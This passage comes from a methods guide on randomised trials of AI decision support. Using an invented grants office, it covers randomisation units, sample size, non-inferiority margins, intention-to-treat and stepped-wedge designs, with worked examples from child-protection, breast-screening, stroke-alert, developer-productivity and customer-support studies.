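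The pilot should also use the full trial's system for assigning applications at random, because such systems can fail. In the Kano study, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first until the researchers corrected it almost four weeks in. That left 491 of the 660 visits for the analysis of physicians' ratings.

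## Randomising cases, workers or sites

After its pilot, the invented grants office has to decide whether the full trial will randomly assign individual applications, caseworkers, or whole teams or sites to each arm. The choice affects how many decisions the trial needs. It also affects what the result means, because a caseworker who sees AI advice on some of her files may begin to decide the others differently.

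| Unit | How the office assigns it | What the comparison estimates | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Software draws an arm for each new application | The effect of a structure on one file, when the caseworker also works under the other structures | Caseworkers carry lessons and habits from one arm to another |
| Caseworker | The office draws an arm for each person before the trial | The effect of working under one structure all the time | There are too few caseworkers to tell the structure's effect from differences between people |
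| Team or site | The agency draws an arm for each workplace | The effect of moving a whole workplace to a structure, including its queues and budget | One unusual site can decide the result |

### Assigning cases

Randomising cases is the most efficient option because every caseworker works in every arm. A careless caseworker is careless under all the structures, so the comparison stays fair.

Assignment should use a hidden random draw so that nobody can predict the result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that in the Dane County bail trial, the judge saw the algorithm's score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. Case numbers are easy to use, but anyone who knows the rule can tell which arm the next case will join. A well-meaning clerk in the grants office might hold back a difficult application until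 it would get a number that comes with AI advice.

The office also needs a rule for people who apply more than once. Grimon and Mills faced this problem in their child-protection trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. The same workers handled both groups and were free to ignore the score, so the trial compared unaided work with advised work.

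Each household stayed in the same arm for all 17 months, however often it was reported. Children averaged 2.2 reports each. If the researchers had randomised the household again at each report, with even odds, three quarters of the families reported twice would have had the score available at least once, leaving few repeat cases for a clean comparison.

Randomising workers would have been almost impossible in this county because about 170 people rotated through the teams. If half of them had been in the arm with the score, all five members of a random team would have been in the same arm only about 6 percent of the time.

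The trial followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Access to the score lowered an index of harm, which combines six kinds of hospital visit, by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The estimated fall in injury admissions is 21 percent (*p* = 0.068) in the 2026 version of the paper, but was 29 percent in the 2025 version. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of the visits gave a weaker result (*p* = 0.100). The evidence that the score protected children is therefore promising but not strong.

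Grimon and Mills also looked for interference between cases. The county can investigate only a limited number of families, so better attention to families in one arm might have meant worse attention to those in the other. They found no sign of this on days when more of the reports came with a score. They also checked whether workers had learned from the scores and applied what they learned to other families, which would have made the measured benefit shrink over time. The benefit was similar for children who entered in the first three quarters of the sample and absent for those in the last, but there was little time left for a difference to appear in that last group. Both checks are too imprecise to rule out interference.

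### Why the share of assisted cases matters

If people change as they get used to an AI, the measured effect depends on how many of their cases come with it. Raji and Liu show this with a simple model. A judge has a decision she would make by default, and when the algorithm recommends something else, she follows it with probability *J*. In one version of the model, she becomes more willing to follow it the more often she sees it:

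*J* = *b* + *k* · *s*

where *s* is the share of her past cases that came with a recommendation, *b* is her willingness to follow the algorithm before she has any experience of it, and *k* is the effect of experience.

Raji and Liu then compare two ways of dividing the same number of assisted cases between two identical judges. Either each judge gets recommendations on half of her cases, or one gets them on every case and the other on none. In the grants office, let *b* and *k* both be 0.4, and suppose the AI recommends refusal 10 percentage points more often than caseworkers would refuse by default. With advice on half of her files, a caseworker follows the AI in 60 percent of disagreements, so the estimated increase in refusals is 6 percentage points. With advice on every file, she follows it in 80 percent, and the estimate is 8 points. Each estimate is correct for its own arrangement,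 so if the office plans to give everyone advice on every file, it needs the 8-point estimate.

A trial that gives judges recommendations on only half of their cases can also overstate the effect of giving them recommendations on every case. Judges may have a limited capacity to act on warnings and take each one less seriously as they receive more. Raji and Liu also model judges who lose trust when they see the algorithm make mistakes, which can happen only if the judges learn the outcomes quickly.

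Raji and Liu applied their models to the Dane County data to see how much this could matter. Redistributing the assisted cases among two or three simulated judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women and barely at all for white men. But the real trial had only one judge, and the simulated judges respond as the models assume, so the simulations show that the problem could be large without establishing that it was large in Dane County.

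The Dane County researchers tested for interference and found none that was statistically significant. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles the order of cases but does not change the share that came with recommendations, so it cannot detect any effect of that share.

Raji and Liu's main results concern what people decide. Wang and Baiocchi calculate how adaptation changes the measured improvement in correct decisions, using three models of how people adapt. Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review dealt with adaptation. In the table, *A* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is again the share of cases with advice, and *h* is how far caseworkers' agreement with the AI would shift if every past case had prompted them to adapt. In the first and third rows, every case with advice prompts adaptation. In the second, only wrong advice does, so the formula also includes 1 − *A*, the share of cases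 the AI gets wrong. The example uses an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, advice on half of the cases and an *h* of 10 percentage points.

| How caseworkers adapt to the AI | Error in the measured benefit in a long trial | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong | −(1 − *s*) · (2*A* − 1) · *h* | 3.5 points too low |
| They agree with it less after seeing its mistakes | (1 − *s*) · (2*A* − 1) · (1 − *A*) · *h* | 0.5 points too high |
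| They learn when it is right and when it is wrong | −(1 − *s*) · *h* | 5 points too low |

The term 2*A* − 1 appears because agreeing with the AI more often helps on the files where the AI is right and hurts on the rest. All three errors disappear when *s* is 1, but then the caseworker has no unaided files to compare against.

To measure this, an office could give 20 caseworkers no advice, another 20 advice on a random half of their files, and a third group of 20 advice on every file. If the assisted files turn out differently in the last two groups, the share of files with advice affects the results. Raji and Liu call for more of these two-level trials. However, comparing groups of caseworkers requires a large number of decisions.

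### How many cases the grants office needs

The earlier calculation assumed that 20 percent of unaided decisions were wrong. Suppose auditors now recheck a sample, phoning both refused and successful applicants, and find that 12 percent were wrong. The office wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 10 percent. It plans three arms (unaided work, advice and AI approval), so it will make three pairwise comparisons.

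Each comparison at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and with three comparisons the overall chance can approach 15 percent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, which makes the threshold for each one about 1.67 percent. The number of cases per arm is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

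Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 0.12 and 0.10; *z*₁ is 2.39, from the corrected threshold; and *z*₂ is 0.84, from the 80 percent power. This gives about 5,120 applications per arm, compared with about 3,840 without the correction, so adding the third arm makes each of the other two about 33 percent larger.

If the office assigns applications at random, each of the 60 caseworkers decides 256 of the 15,360 applications. At 15 applications a week, that takes about 17 weeks. The audits may be harder to arrange than the decisions. At half an hour each, they would keep about 13 auditors busy full time throughout the trial.

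### Why assigning workers needs so many workers

If the office assigns caseworkers instead, with 20 in each arm, it learns much less from the same 5,120 applications per arm. Two decisions by one caseworker resemble each other more than two decisions by different caseworkers, since some are more careful than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between caseworkers.

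When each caseworker decides *m* applications, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be for independent decisions by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ.

The 1 is the contribution of a decision's own variation. The rest comes from its correlation of ρ with each of the same caseworker's *m* − 1 other decisions. Dividing the number of applications by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative. With 20 caseworkers per arm and a ρ of 0.02, it grows very slowly:

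| Applications per caseworker | Applications per arm | Design effect | Effective sample per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (one week) | 300 | 1.28 | 234 |
| 256 (17 weeks) | 5,120 | 6.1 | 839 |
| 780 (a year) | 15,600 | 16.6 | 941 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,000 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of caseworkers divided by ρ, or 20 / 0.02 = 1,000. With more applications, the office can measure the same 20 people more precisely, but it can't learn what another 20 would have done. To reach an effective sample of 5,120, it would need at least 103 caseworkers in each arm, however long the trial ran. With 20, the smallest fall it could reliably detect is from 12 percent to about 7.

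Even a ρ of 0.02 means quite large differences between caseworkers. With an average error rate of 12 percent, about two thirds of them have rates between roughly 7 and 17 percent. The office can reduce the effect of these differences by measuring each caseworker's error rate before the trial and adjusting for it. If the earlier rates explain half of the differences, ρ falls to about 0.01 and the ceiling doubles to 2,000, which is still far too low.

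Assigning workers to arms also requires distributing files fairly among them. If supervisors give the hardest applications to the caseworkers they trust most, the arms will differ in their cases as well as their structure. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which assigned clinicians, had a related problem because its two arms had different mixes of clinics.

Assigning applications gives the office a more precise estimate than assigning caseworkers, but interference may distort it more. With 256 applications per caseworker, the typical random error in the difference between two arms is 0.6 percentage points if the office assigns applications and 1.5 points if it assigns caseworkers. Assigning caseworkers is therefore more accurate only if interference would shift the result from assigning applications by more than about 1.4 points. The shift would be that large in two out of three examples drawn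 from Wang and Baiocchi's models. Their own simulations, which use a version with staggered start and stop dates, also favour assigning decisions when there are few decision-makers and they adapt only slightly.

For an office of 60 looking for a 2-point improvement, randomising applications is probably better than randomising caseworkers, which would usually miss an improvement of that size. The office should then check whether the error rate on unaided files moves away from its pre-trial level. If it falls steadily, caseworkers may be learning from the AI, and the true benefit may be larger than the measured one.

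### Assigning teams and sites

Sometimes caseworkers cannot work under different structures side by side without one arm affecting the other. Under AI approval, for example, a week with many disputes will delay any unaided files that the second caseworker also has to decide. If the monthly grant budget is fixed, every extra grant in one arm leaves less money for the other. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites when decision-makers influence one another's opinion of the AI or compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds. A comparison of sites includes the effects of gossip, queues and budgets, which would also be present if the structure were introduced for real.

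But there are usually very few sites. If the agency behind the invented office has six offices and assigns three to AI approval and three to unaided work, it can choose them in 20 ways. Even the clearest result, with every office in one arm doing better than every office in the other, would happen by luck in 2 of those 20 draws, so a test that relies only on the random draw could never reach the 5 percent level. With eight offices there are 70 possible draws, and the probability of an equally clear result by luck is about 3 percent. Pairing similar offices and drawing one from each pair makes the arms more alike, but three pairs allow only eight different draws.

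The design effect applies here too, but the cluster is the office instead of the caseworker. Even if ρ for offices were only 0.005, three offices per arm could not provide an effective sample of more than 600 per arm, however many cases they handled.

### Better, or merely no worse

The calculations so far are for superiority trials, which test whether one structure leads to fewer errors than another. But the office might want AI advice because it saves time, and accept it as long as decisions get no worse. No trial can show that two structures are exactly equal, so the office has to choose a margin, which is the largest increase in errors it would accept in return for the time saved. Advice is *non-inferior* if the whole confidence interval for the increase in errors is below that margin.

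With 5,120 applications per arm and a margin of 2 percentage points, the results might look like this (without the correction for multiple comparisons):

| Errors with advice minus errors without | 95 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 points | −3.1 to −0.5 | Advice is superior |
| −0.2 points | −1.5 to 1.1 | Advice is non-inferior but not shown to be superior |
| 1.2 points | −0.1 to 2.5 | Neither |

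The last row shows why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse". The difference could be due to chance, but advice could also be causing 2.5 extra errors per 100 applications. Small trials nearly always produce this result, and an enthusiastic manager can easily mistake it for evidence that advice does no harm.

The office has to set the margin before it sees any results, as it does with the relative cost of the two errors. Otherwise, someone could make advice pass on the middle result by choosing 1.5 points, or fail by choosing 1. The margin should be based on what the errors cost. At 900 applications a week, a margin of 2 points means accepting up to 18 more wrong decisions every week, and the office should decide whether the time saved is worth that. A stricter margin requires a larger trial. If the two structures are equally good, showing non-inferiority takes about 4,100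 applications per arm with a margin of 2 points and about 16,600 with a margin of 1.

One study can use both standards. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography AI with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, using a non-inferiority margin of 5 percent. The AI was superior in sensitivity, finding 54.1 percent of cancers against the reader's 43.7. It was non-inferior in specificity, the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared, at 94.3 percent against 95.2. That is 9 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and the margin would have allowed about 50. Whether 50 would have been acceptable is a judgement about worry and unnecessary tests, not a statistical question.

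### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial of breast screening, which published results in January 2026, combined individual assignment with a non-inferiority design. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to one of two workflows, described in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. In the standard workflow, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

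Radiologists still made the decisions, so this was a form of advice, but the AI also determined how many people read each case. The trial therefore compares two complete workflows and can't show how much of any difference came from the highlighting and how much from the number of readers.

A non-inferiority design makes sense here because the AI workflow cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening services would gain from that saving even if the AI found no additional cancers, as long as it didn't miss more. In the January results, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result doesn't support Live Science's report that AI-supported screening reduced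 interval cancers. The 12 percent figure alone doesn't establish non-inferiority either, because that depends on how much higher the true rate with AI could still be.

The trial also shows how the answer to a superiority question can change as data accumulate. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers presented this as evidence that detection had not declined. The position paper gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. This is why the interval cancers are so important.

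### When people don't follow their arm

Caseworkers will not always follow the procedure for an application's assigned arm. Some will ignore the AI's advice, and others will ask a colleague what the AI recommended on a similar file. The office should still analyse every application in the arm it was randomly assigned to. Everett and colleagues followed this rule, called intention-to-treat, in their study of doctors.

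Comparing the files on which caseworkers actually used the advice is tempting but can give badly wrong answers. Suppose that advice is useless, that caseworkers get 4 percent of easy files and 20 percent of hard files wrong, and that they open the advice mostly when a file is hard:

| Advice arm (invented) | Easy files | Hard files | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker opened the advice | 100 | 400 | 84 of 500 (16.8 percent) |
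| Caseworker did not open it | 400 | 100 | 36 of 500 (7.2 percent) |
| Whole arm | 500 | 500 | 120 of 1,000 (12 percent) |

In the unaided arm, which has the same mix of files, caseworkers also get 12 percent wrong. Comparing this arm with only the files where caseworkers opened the advice would make useless advice look harmful. Comparing the full arms correctly shows that the advice has no effect.

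In Grimon and Mills's trial, social workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The fall of 0.05 standard deviations in the harm index is the average effect of access to the score across all the children in that arm, including those whose scores nobody looked up. Dividing it by 0.73 gives about 0.07, an estimate of the effect where workers used the score. The division assumes that access made no difference in the other cases. This assumption has some support, because the system was temporarily unavailable for 11 percent of the children in the score arm, and their outcomes resembled those of the children without access. There was also non-compliance in the control group, where changes in family structure gave workers access to the score for 80 children.

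Analysing cases by their assigned arm keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If caseworkers open the advice on 80 percent of the applications that come with it and see it on 10 percent of those meant to be unaided, the arms differ in advice use by only 70 percentage points. A true benefit of 2 points is then measured as 1.4, and the trial needs about twice as many applications to detect it.

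This makes a superiority trial cautious, but it can make a non-inferiority trial too lenient. If nobody in the advice arm opens the advice, caseworkers in both arms will make about the same number of mistakes, and advice will appear to be no worse. An office with a non-inferiority question should therefore record how often caseworkers followed the rule, and decide in advance how much they must use the advice before it accepts the result.

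If the office has assigned caseworkers to arms and one who receives AI advice goes on holiday, an unaided colleague may finish her files. The office should count each file in the arm of the caseworker who first received it, and pass it to someone in the same arm where possible. Second readers under AI approval should come from that arm's own 20 caseworkers, so that nobody works under two structures.

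### When people refuse to work without AI

The unaided arm may be the hardest to fill. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, ran into this problem in its experiments on software developers. In the first, which had 16 participants according to Fortune, developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. Access to the AI tools of early 2025 made tasks take 19 percent longer. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer consider its results reliable.

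The main reason was that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

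Among the 10 developers who returned from the first experiment, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Among the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, since the missing people and tasks were those for which developers expected AI to help most. That is plausible, but METR's first experiment had shown that developers' own estimates of their speed can be unreliable. Some developers also worked on other tasks while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record.

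Assigning developers instead of tasks would not have solved this. METR points out that developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but a developer who dislikes giving up AI on half of her work would dislike giving it up entirely even more. The experiment would also have less power to detect an effect, for the same reason as in the grants office.

Giving everyone AI is one way to avoid refusals. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot, set all participants the same programming task and randomly assigned them an older or a newer model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, but not what either adds to unaided work.

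Unlike METR's developers, caseworkers in the grants office don't choose which applications arrive, but they could still put off the ones they must assess without AI. The software should therefore record every assigned application, finished or not, and the office should decide before the trial how to count those that miss the deadline.

The office should also ask who is willing to work unaided before it randomly assigns any arms. If 12 of the 60 caseworkers decline, the results will not cover them, but the comparison among the other 48 will remain fair. To keep the total the same, each of the 48 would have to decide 320 applications instead of 256, which adds about four weeks. If the 12 instead agree and then drop out when they receive unaided files, the unaided arm loses the people who rely on AI most while the other arms keep them, and a larger sample will not correct that bias.

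## Stepped introduction and changes over time

Caseworkers who would refuse to work without AI for a whole trial may agree to wait a few months for it. An office can use this by giving advice to one group after another, at randomly assigned dates, until everyone has it. This is a stepped-wedge design. In the invented grants office, 60 caseworkers could draw lots for four start dates, with 15 starting on each:

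| Caseworkers | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | Unaided | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Second 15 | Unaided | Unaided | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Third 15 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided | Advice | Advice |
| Fourth 15 | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided | Unaided | Advice |

Drawing the order of the groups by lot matters because managers might otherwise start with the keenest people. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) point out in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that this rules out systematically biased allocation even when there are few groups to randomise.

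### Why calendar time needs its own term

Half of the 20 cells in the table are assisted. The average assisted cell is in month 4, while the average unaided cell is in month 2. Suppose advice has no effect, but errors fall by 1 percentage point a month because applicants are getting used to a clearer form. If the office compares all assisted decisions with all unaided ones, advice will seem to prevent 2 errors per 100 applications. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a guide to reporting such trials, says that few other randomised designs create this kind of confounding, and therefore requires researchers to report whether and how they adjusted for time.

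The standard adjustment comes from Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*:

*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δ · *X*ᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

| Term | Meaning in the grants office |
|---|---|
| *Y*ᵢⱼₖ | Result of application *k*, decided by caseworker *i* in month *j* (1 if wrong, 0 if right) |
| μ | Average error rate in month 1, when nobody has advice |
| βⱼ | How much month *j* differs from month 1 for everyone |
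| *X*ᵢⱼ | 1 if caseworker *i* has advice in month *j*, otherwise 0 |
| δ | The effect of advice, which the office wants to know |
| αᵢ | How far caseworker *i*'s own error rate is from the average |
| εᵢⱼₖ | Everything else about the application, including luck |

The β terms deal with the clearer form of change over time. If errors fall in month 3 among caseworkers who are still waiting for advice, the model attributes the fall to that month rather than to δ. The α terms let the model compare each caseworker with herself, so a careless caseworker who starts receiving advice early doesn't make the advice look bad.

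The estimate of δ therefore combines two comparisons, which *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls vertical and horizontal. The vertical one compares caseworkers with and without advice in the same month, so random assignment still protects it. The horizontal one compares the same caseworkers before and after they get advice, so it depends on adjusting correctly for changes over time. Months 1 and 5 have no vertical comparison because all caseworkers are working the same way.

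### When the effect grows or fades

The model has only one δ, so it treats the effect of advice as immediate and constant. But caseworkers may need months to learn where the AI goes wrong, or may gradually stop checking its advice.

*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the effect changes with exposure, which is the time since a person or site started using the new arrangement, the model estimates a weighted sum of the effects in each month of exposure. With four start dates and no lasting differences between caseworkers, the weights for months one to four are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the effect in the fourth month does not contribute to the estimate.

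Lasting differences between caseworkers make this worse, because some weights become negative. The weights then depend on φ, the share of the variation in caseworkers' monthly averages that comes from those lasting differences. If each caseworker decides 60 applications a month and the intraclass correlation is 0.02, as in the earlier example, φ is about 0.55. The table uses 0.5 for simplicity, with two invented patterns for the number of errors that advice prevents per 100 applications:

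| Month of exposure | Weight | Benefit grows | Benefit fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | −0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | −0.15 | 3 | 0 |
| True average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model's estimate | | −0.25 | 3.25 |

When the benefit of advice grows, the model's estimate shows advice slightly increasing errors, although it did not increase them in any month. When the benefit fades, the estimated benefit is larger than the true benefit was in any month.

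The negative weights come from the way the model estimates the month terms. In month 5, the last 15 caseworkers get advice, and the other 45 already have it. To separate the effect of advice on the last group from the effect of the month, the model has to use the change among those 45. If they are still improving with practice, their improvement goes into the term for month 5, and the model subtracts it from the last group's gain.

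The usual remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month of exposure and then average them. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach, called the exposure time indicator model, for estimating a time-averaged effect. The office could also make each step longer, or leave out data from the first few weeks after each start date, while people are still learning. Leaving out that data helps only if the effect has settled by then.

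### When a parallel trial is better

Allowing the effect to change makes the estimate less precise. The next table compares designs for the invented office, each using 18,000 applications over five months and starting from a 12 percent error rate:

| Design | Smallest fall in errors the office could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| Stepped wedge, assuming a constant effect | 2.3 points |
| Parallel trial: all unaided in month 1, then a random half get advice | 2.7 points |
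| Stepped wedge, allowing the effect to change with exposure | 3.4 points |
| Random assignment of applications | 1.4 points |

The stepped wedge is more precise than the parallel trial only if the office assumes that the effect of advice stays constant over time. A parallel trial doesn't need that assumption to estimate the average effect over the four months, because everyone who gets advice starts on the same day and the office can compare the two halves in every month. Randomly assigning applications is still the most precise design, but a caseworker's assisted and unaided files can interfere with each other.

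Hemming and Taljaard (2020) argue in *Reflection on modern methods* that a stepped wedge also carries a greater risk of bias than a parallel trial if researchers model the trend over time wrongly. They consider this a particular problem when there are few sites and they differ a lot. *Five questions* argues that a stepped wedge gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations if an organisation is introducing something for its benefits and has to do so in phases anyway. But if the main purpose is to measure the effect and nobody doubts the benefit, it finds no ethical justification for making some groups wait.

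A stepped wedge makes sense for the grants office if management has already decided to introduce advice and can train only 15 people a month. Choosing the training order by lottery then adds almost no burden. If management is still deciding whether to use AI at all, it should run a parallel trial or randomise applications. Either design also avoids ending the experiment with everyone on a system that may not work.

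### Stroke alerts in four Houston hospitals

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. The sooner they start, the better the patient's chances. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for these blockages on CT scans and alerts the care team on their phones within minutes. Clinicians still make the decisions, so the trial compared unaided work with a form of advice.

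Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched on the alerts one after another between January 2021 and February 2022. The researchers chose not to randomise patients because many people must work together quickly to treat a stroke, and uncertainty about whether an alert would come could have harmed care. They were also reluctant to withhold the software for long because the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it, earlier studies had reported benefits, and Medicare paid hospitals extra for using it.

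The analysis covered 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts were fully in use and 103 after. With the alerts, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95 percent interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100 minutes.

However, the main analysis didn't adjust for calendar time. When the researchers added months since the trial began, the estimate barely changed (11.3 minutes) but became much less certain, with the interval widening to between 0.5 and 22.1 minutes. They found no trend in treatment times among the patients treated before the alerts or among those treated after, which is some reassurance.

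The small number of hospitals also limited the randomisation. Four hospitals can be ordered in 24 ways, but the researchers put the large academic centre last because it needed more time to prepare, which left only six. A test based only on the random order therefore could not produce a *p*-value below 1 in 6, and the reported interval depends instead on the statistical model. If one hospital had hired a second night team in the same month as its alerts began, no analysis could reliably separate their effects. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that all four hospitals belong to one health system, but they don't discuss the small number of hospitals.

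Deaths fell from 31 to 13 percent. A gain of 11 minutes is unlikely to explain such a large fall, and the trial found no clear improvement in patients' independence after 90 days (odds ratio 1.3, interval 0.42 to 4.0). The researchers note that fewer of the later patients had blockages in the internal carotid artery, although that difference could be due to chance. The fall in deaths probably reflects differences between the earlier and later patients rather than a benefit of the software.

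The alerts also arrived with a shared messaging system and scans on everyone's phone. Staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they acted, which may have sped them up too. The 11 minutes are therefore the effect of the whole package. The hospitals sent scans to the software from the start but held back the alerts until each start date, which is well worth copying because technical problems could come out before anyone depended on the software.

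### A staggered introduction without a lottery

Organisations often introduce AI in stages without randomising the order. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions for a large American software company. Some gained access to an assistant based on GPT-3, now a very old model, which suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Access spread slowly because two trainers ran small three-hour sessions. Managers chose who attended and when.

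The analysis resembles the Hussey and Hughes model, with a term for each month, a term for each agent and a term for having access to the AI. What is missing is the lottery, and the estimate depends heavily on what the researchers adjust for:

| Comparison | Extra customer problems solved per hour with AI |
|---|---|
| Agents using AI against agents who never got it | 0.8 |
| After adjusting for month and location | 0.47 |
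| After also adjusting for each agent and their time in the job | 0.30 |

The final estimate is a 15 percent gain, after adjustments removed more than half of the raw difference. Some of that difference may have come from how agents were chosen, because those who later got the AI were already solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

Adjusting for each agent removes differences that stay the same, but it doesn't correct for managers choosing people for access who are about to improve. To check for this, the researchers based the estimate on when the first person in an agent's team gained access, instead of when the agent did. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55. The check supports the claim that the AI helped but leaves the size of the benefit rather uncertain.

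The company had run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no information on who was in its control group. They therefore had to compare the pilot's AI users with all the other agents who had no access. An office that runs a randomised trial should keep a record of who was in each group.

### Gaining and losing assistance at random dates

In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, nobody who has received advice later loses it, so the trial can't show whether caseworkers who have used AI for months would still decide well without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a "double wedge" to test this. Some people have assistance throughout, some never have it, some gain it at random dates, and others start with it and lose it at random dates.

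The simplest version needs one switching date and four groups. Suppose the invented office runs it for six months and measures the share of correct decisions in the last month:

| Group | Months 1 to 5 | Month 6 | Correct in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | Unaided | Unaided | 88 percent |
| Newly assisted | Unaided | Advice | 92 percent |
| Always assisted | Advice | Advice | 90.6 percent |
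| Assistance removed | Advice | Unaided | 86 percent |

Comparing these groups gives four effects:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global effect | Always assisted minus never assisted | +2.6 points |
| Immediate effect | Newly assisted minus never assisted | +4 points |
| Habituation effect | Always assisted minus newly assisted | −1.4 points |
| Skilling effect | Assistance removed minus never assisted | −2 points |

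The global effect is always the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. It is what the office gains by giving everyone advice permanently, about 23 more correct decisions a week at 900 applications. A short trial would measure something closer to the immediate effect and overstate the weekly gain as 36. The negative skilling effect means that when the system is down, the office makes 18 more mistakes a week than if it had never used AI.

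An office that tests its AI by switching it off would also get the wrong answer. Accuracy would drop by 4.6 percentage points, from 90.6 to 86 percent, but this would overstate the value of the advice because 2 of those points are skill the caseworkers lost while using the AI.

Randomising applications has the same weakness. Suppose caseworkers who get advice on half their files show half the habituation and half the loss of skill. They would decide 91.3 percent of assisted files and 87 percent of unaided files correctly, a difference of 4.3 points. Lost skill therefore makes advice look better than it is, whereas in the earlier examples, caseworkers' learning from the AI made it look worse.

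### What the pattern of effects can tell an office

If advice helps less over time, as in the example, caseworkers may have started to accept everything the AI recommends or to ignore it. The four effects don't show which happened, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people. The office could also check its logs, since agreement with the AI would rise if caseworkers were accepting everything and fall if they were ignoring it. Further training or showing advice only on the files where it is most useful might help with either problem.

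If AI advice harms decisions at first but improves them later, the office should let people practise on past cases before they use the AI on real ones. A display that is easier to use might also shorten the learning period.

The design can also separate habituation from other changes over time. Suppose the benefit of advice falls from 4 points in the first month to 2.6 in the sixth. If caseworkers who first receive advice in the sixth month still gain 4 points, the decline comes from long use. If they gain only 2.6, something else has changed, such as the mix of applications or the experience of the unaided caseworkers.

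The customer support study contains some evidence on both questions. Agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time. The third of agents who followed them least at first did so less than 20 percent of the time, and that rate had risen by more than half by the fifth month. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have come to rely on it too much.

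When the assistant broke down, however, the chats of agents who had used it were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they got it. The gain was larger for agents who had used the assistant for several months. It appeared among those who had followed the suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests that agents learned from the assistant, at least how to work faster. But the breakdowns were rare, the chats during them may have differed from others, and the researchers couldn't tell whether agents solved the customers' problems in those chats. The study gives little reason to assume that grant decisions would remain as accurate.

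### The cost of measuring all four effects

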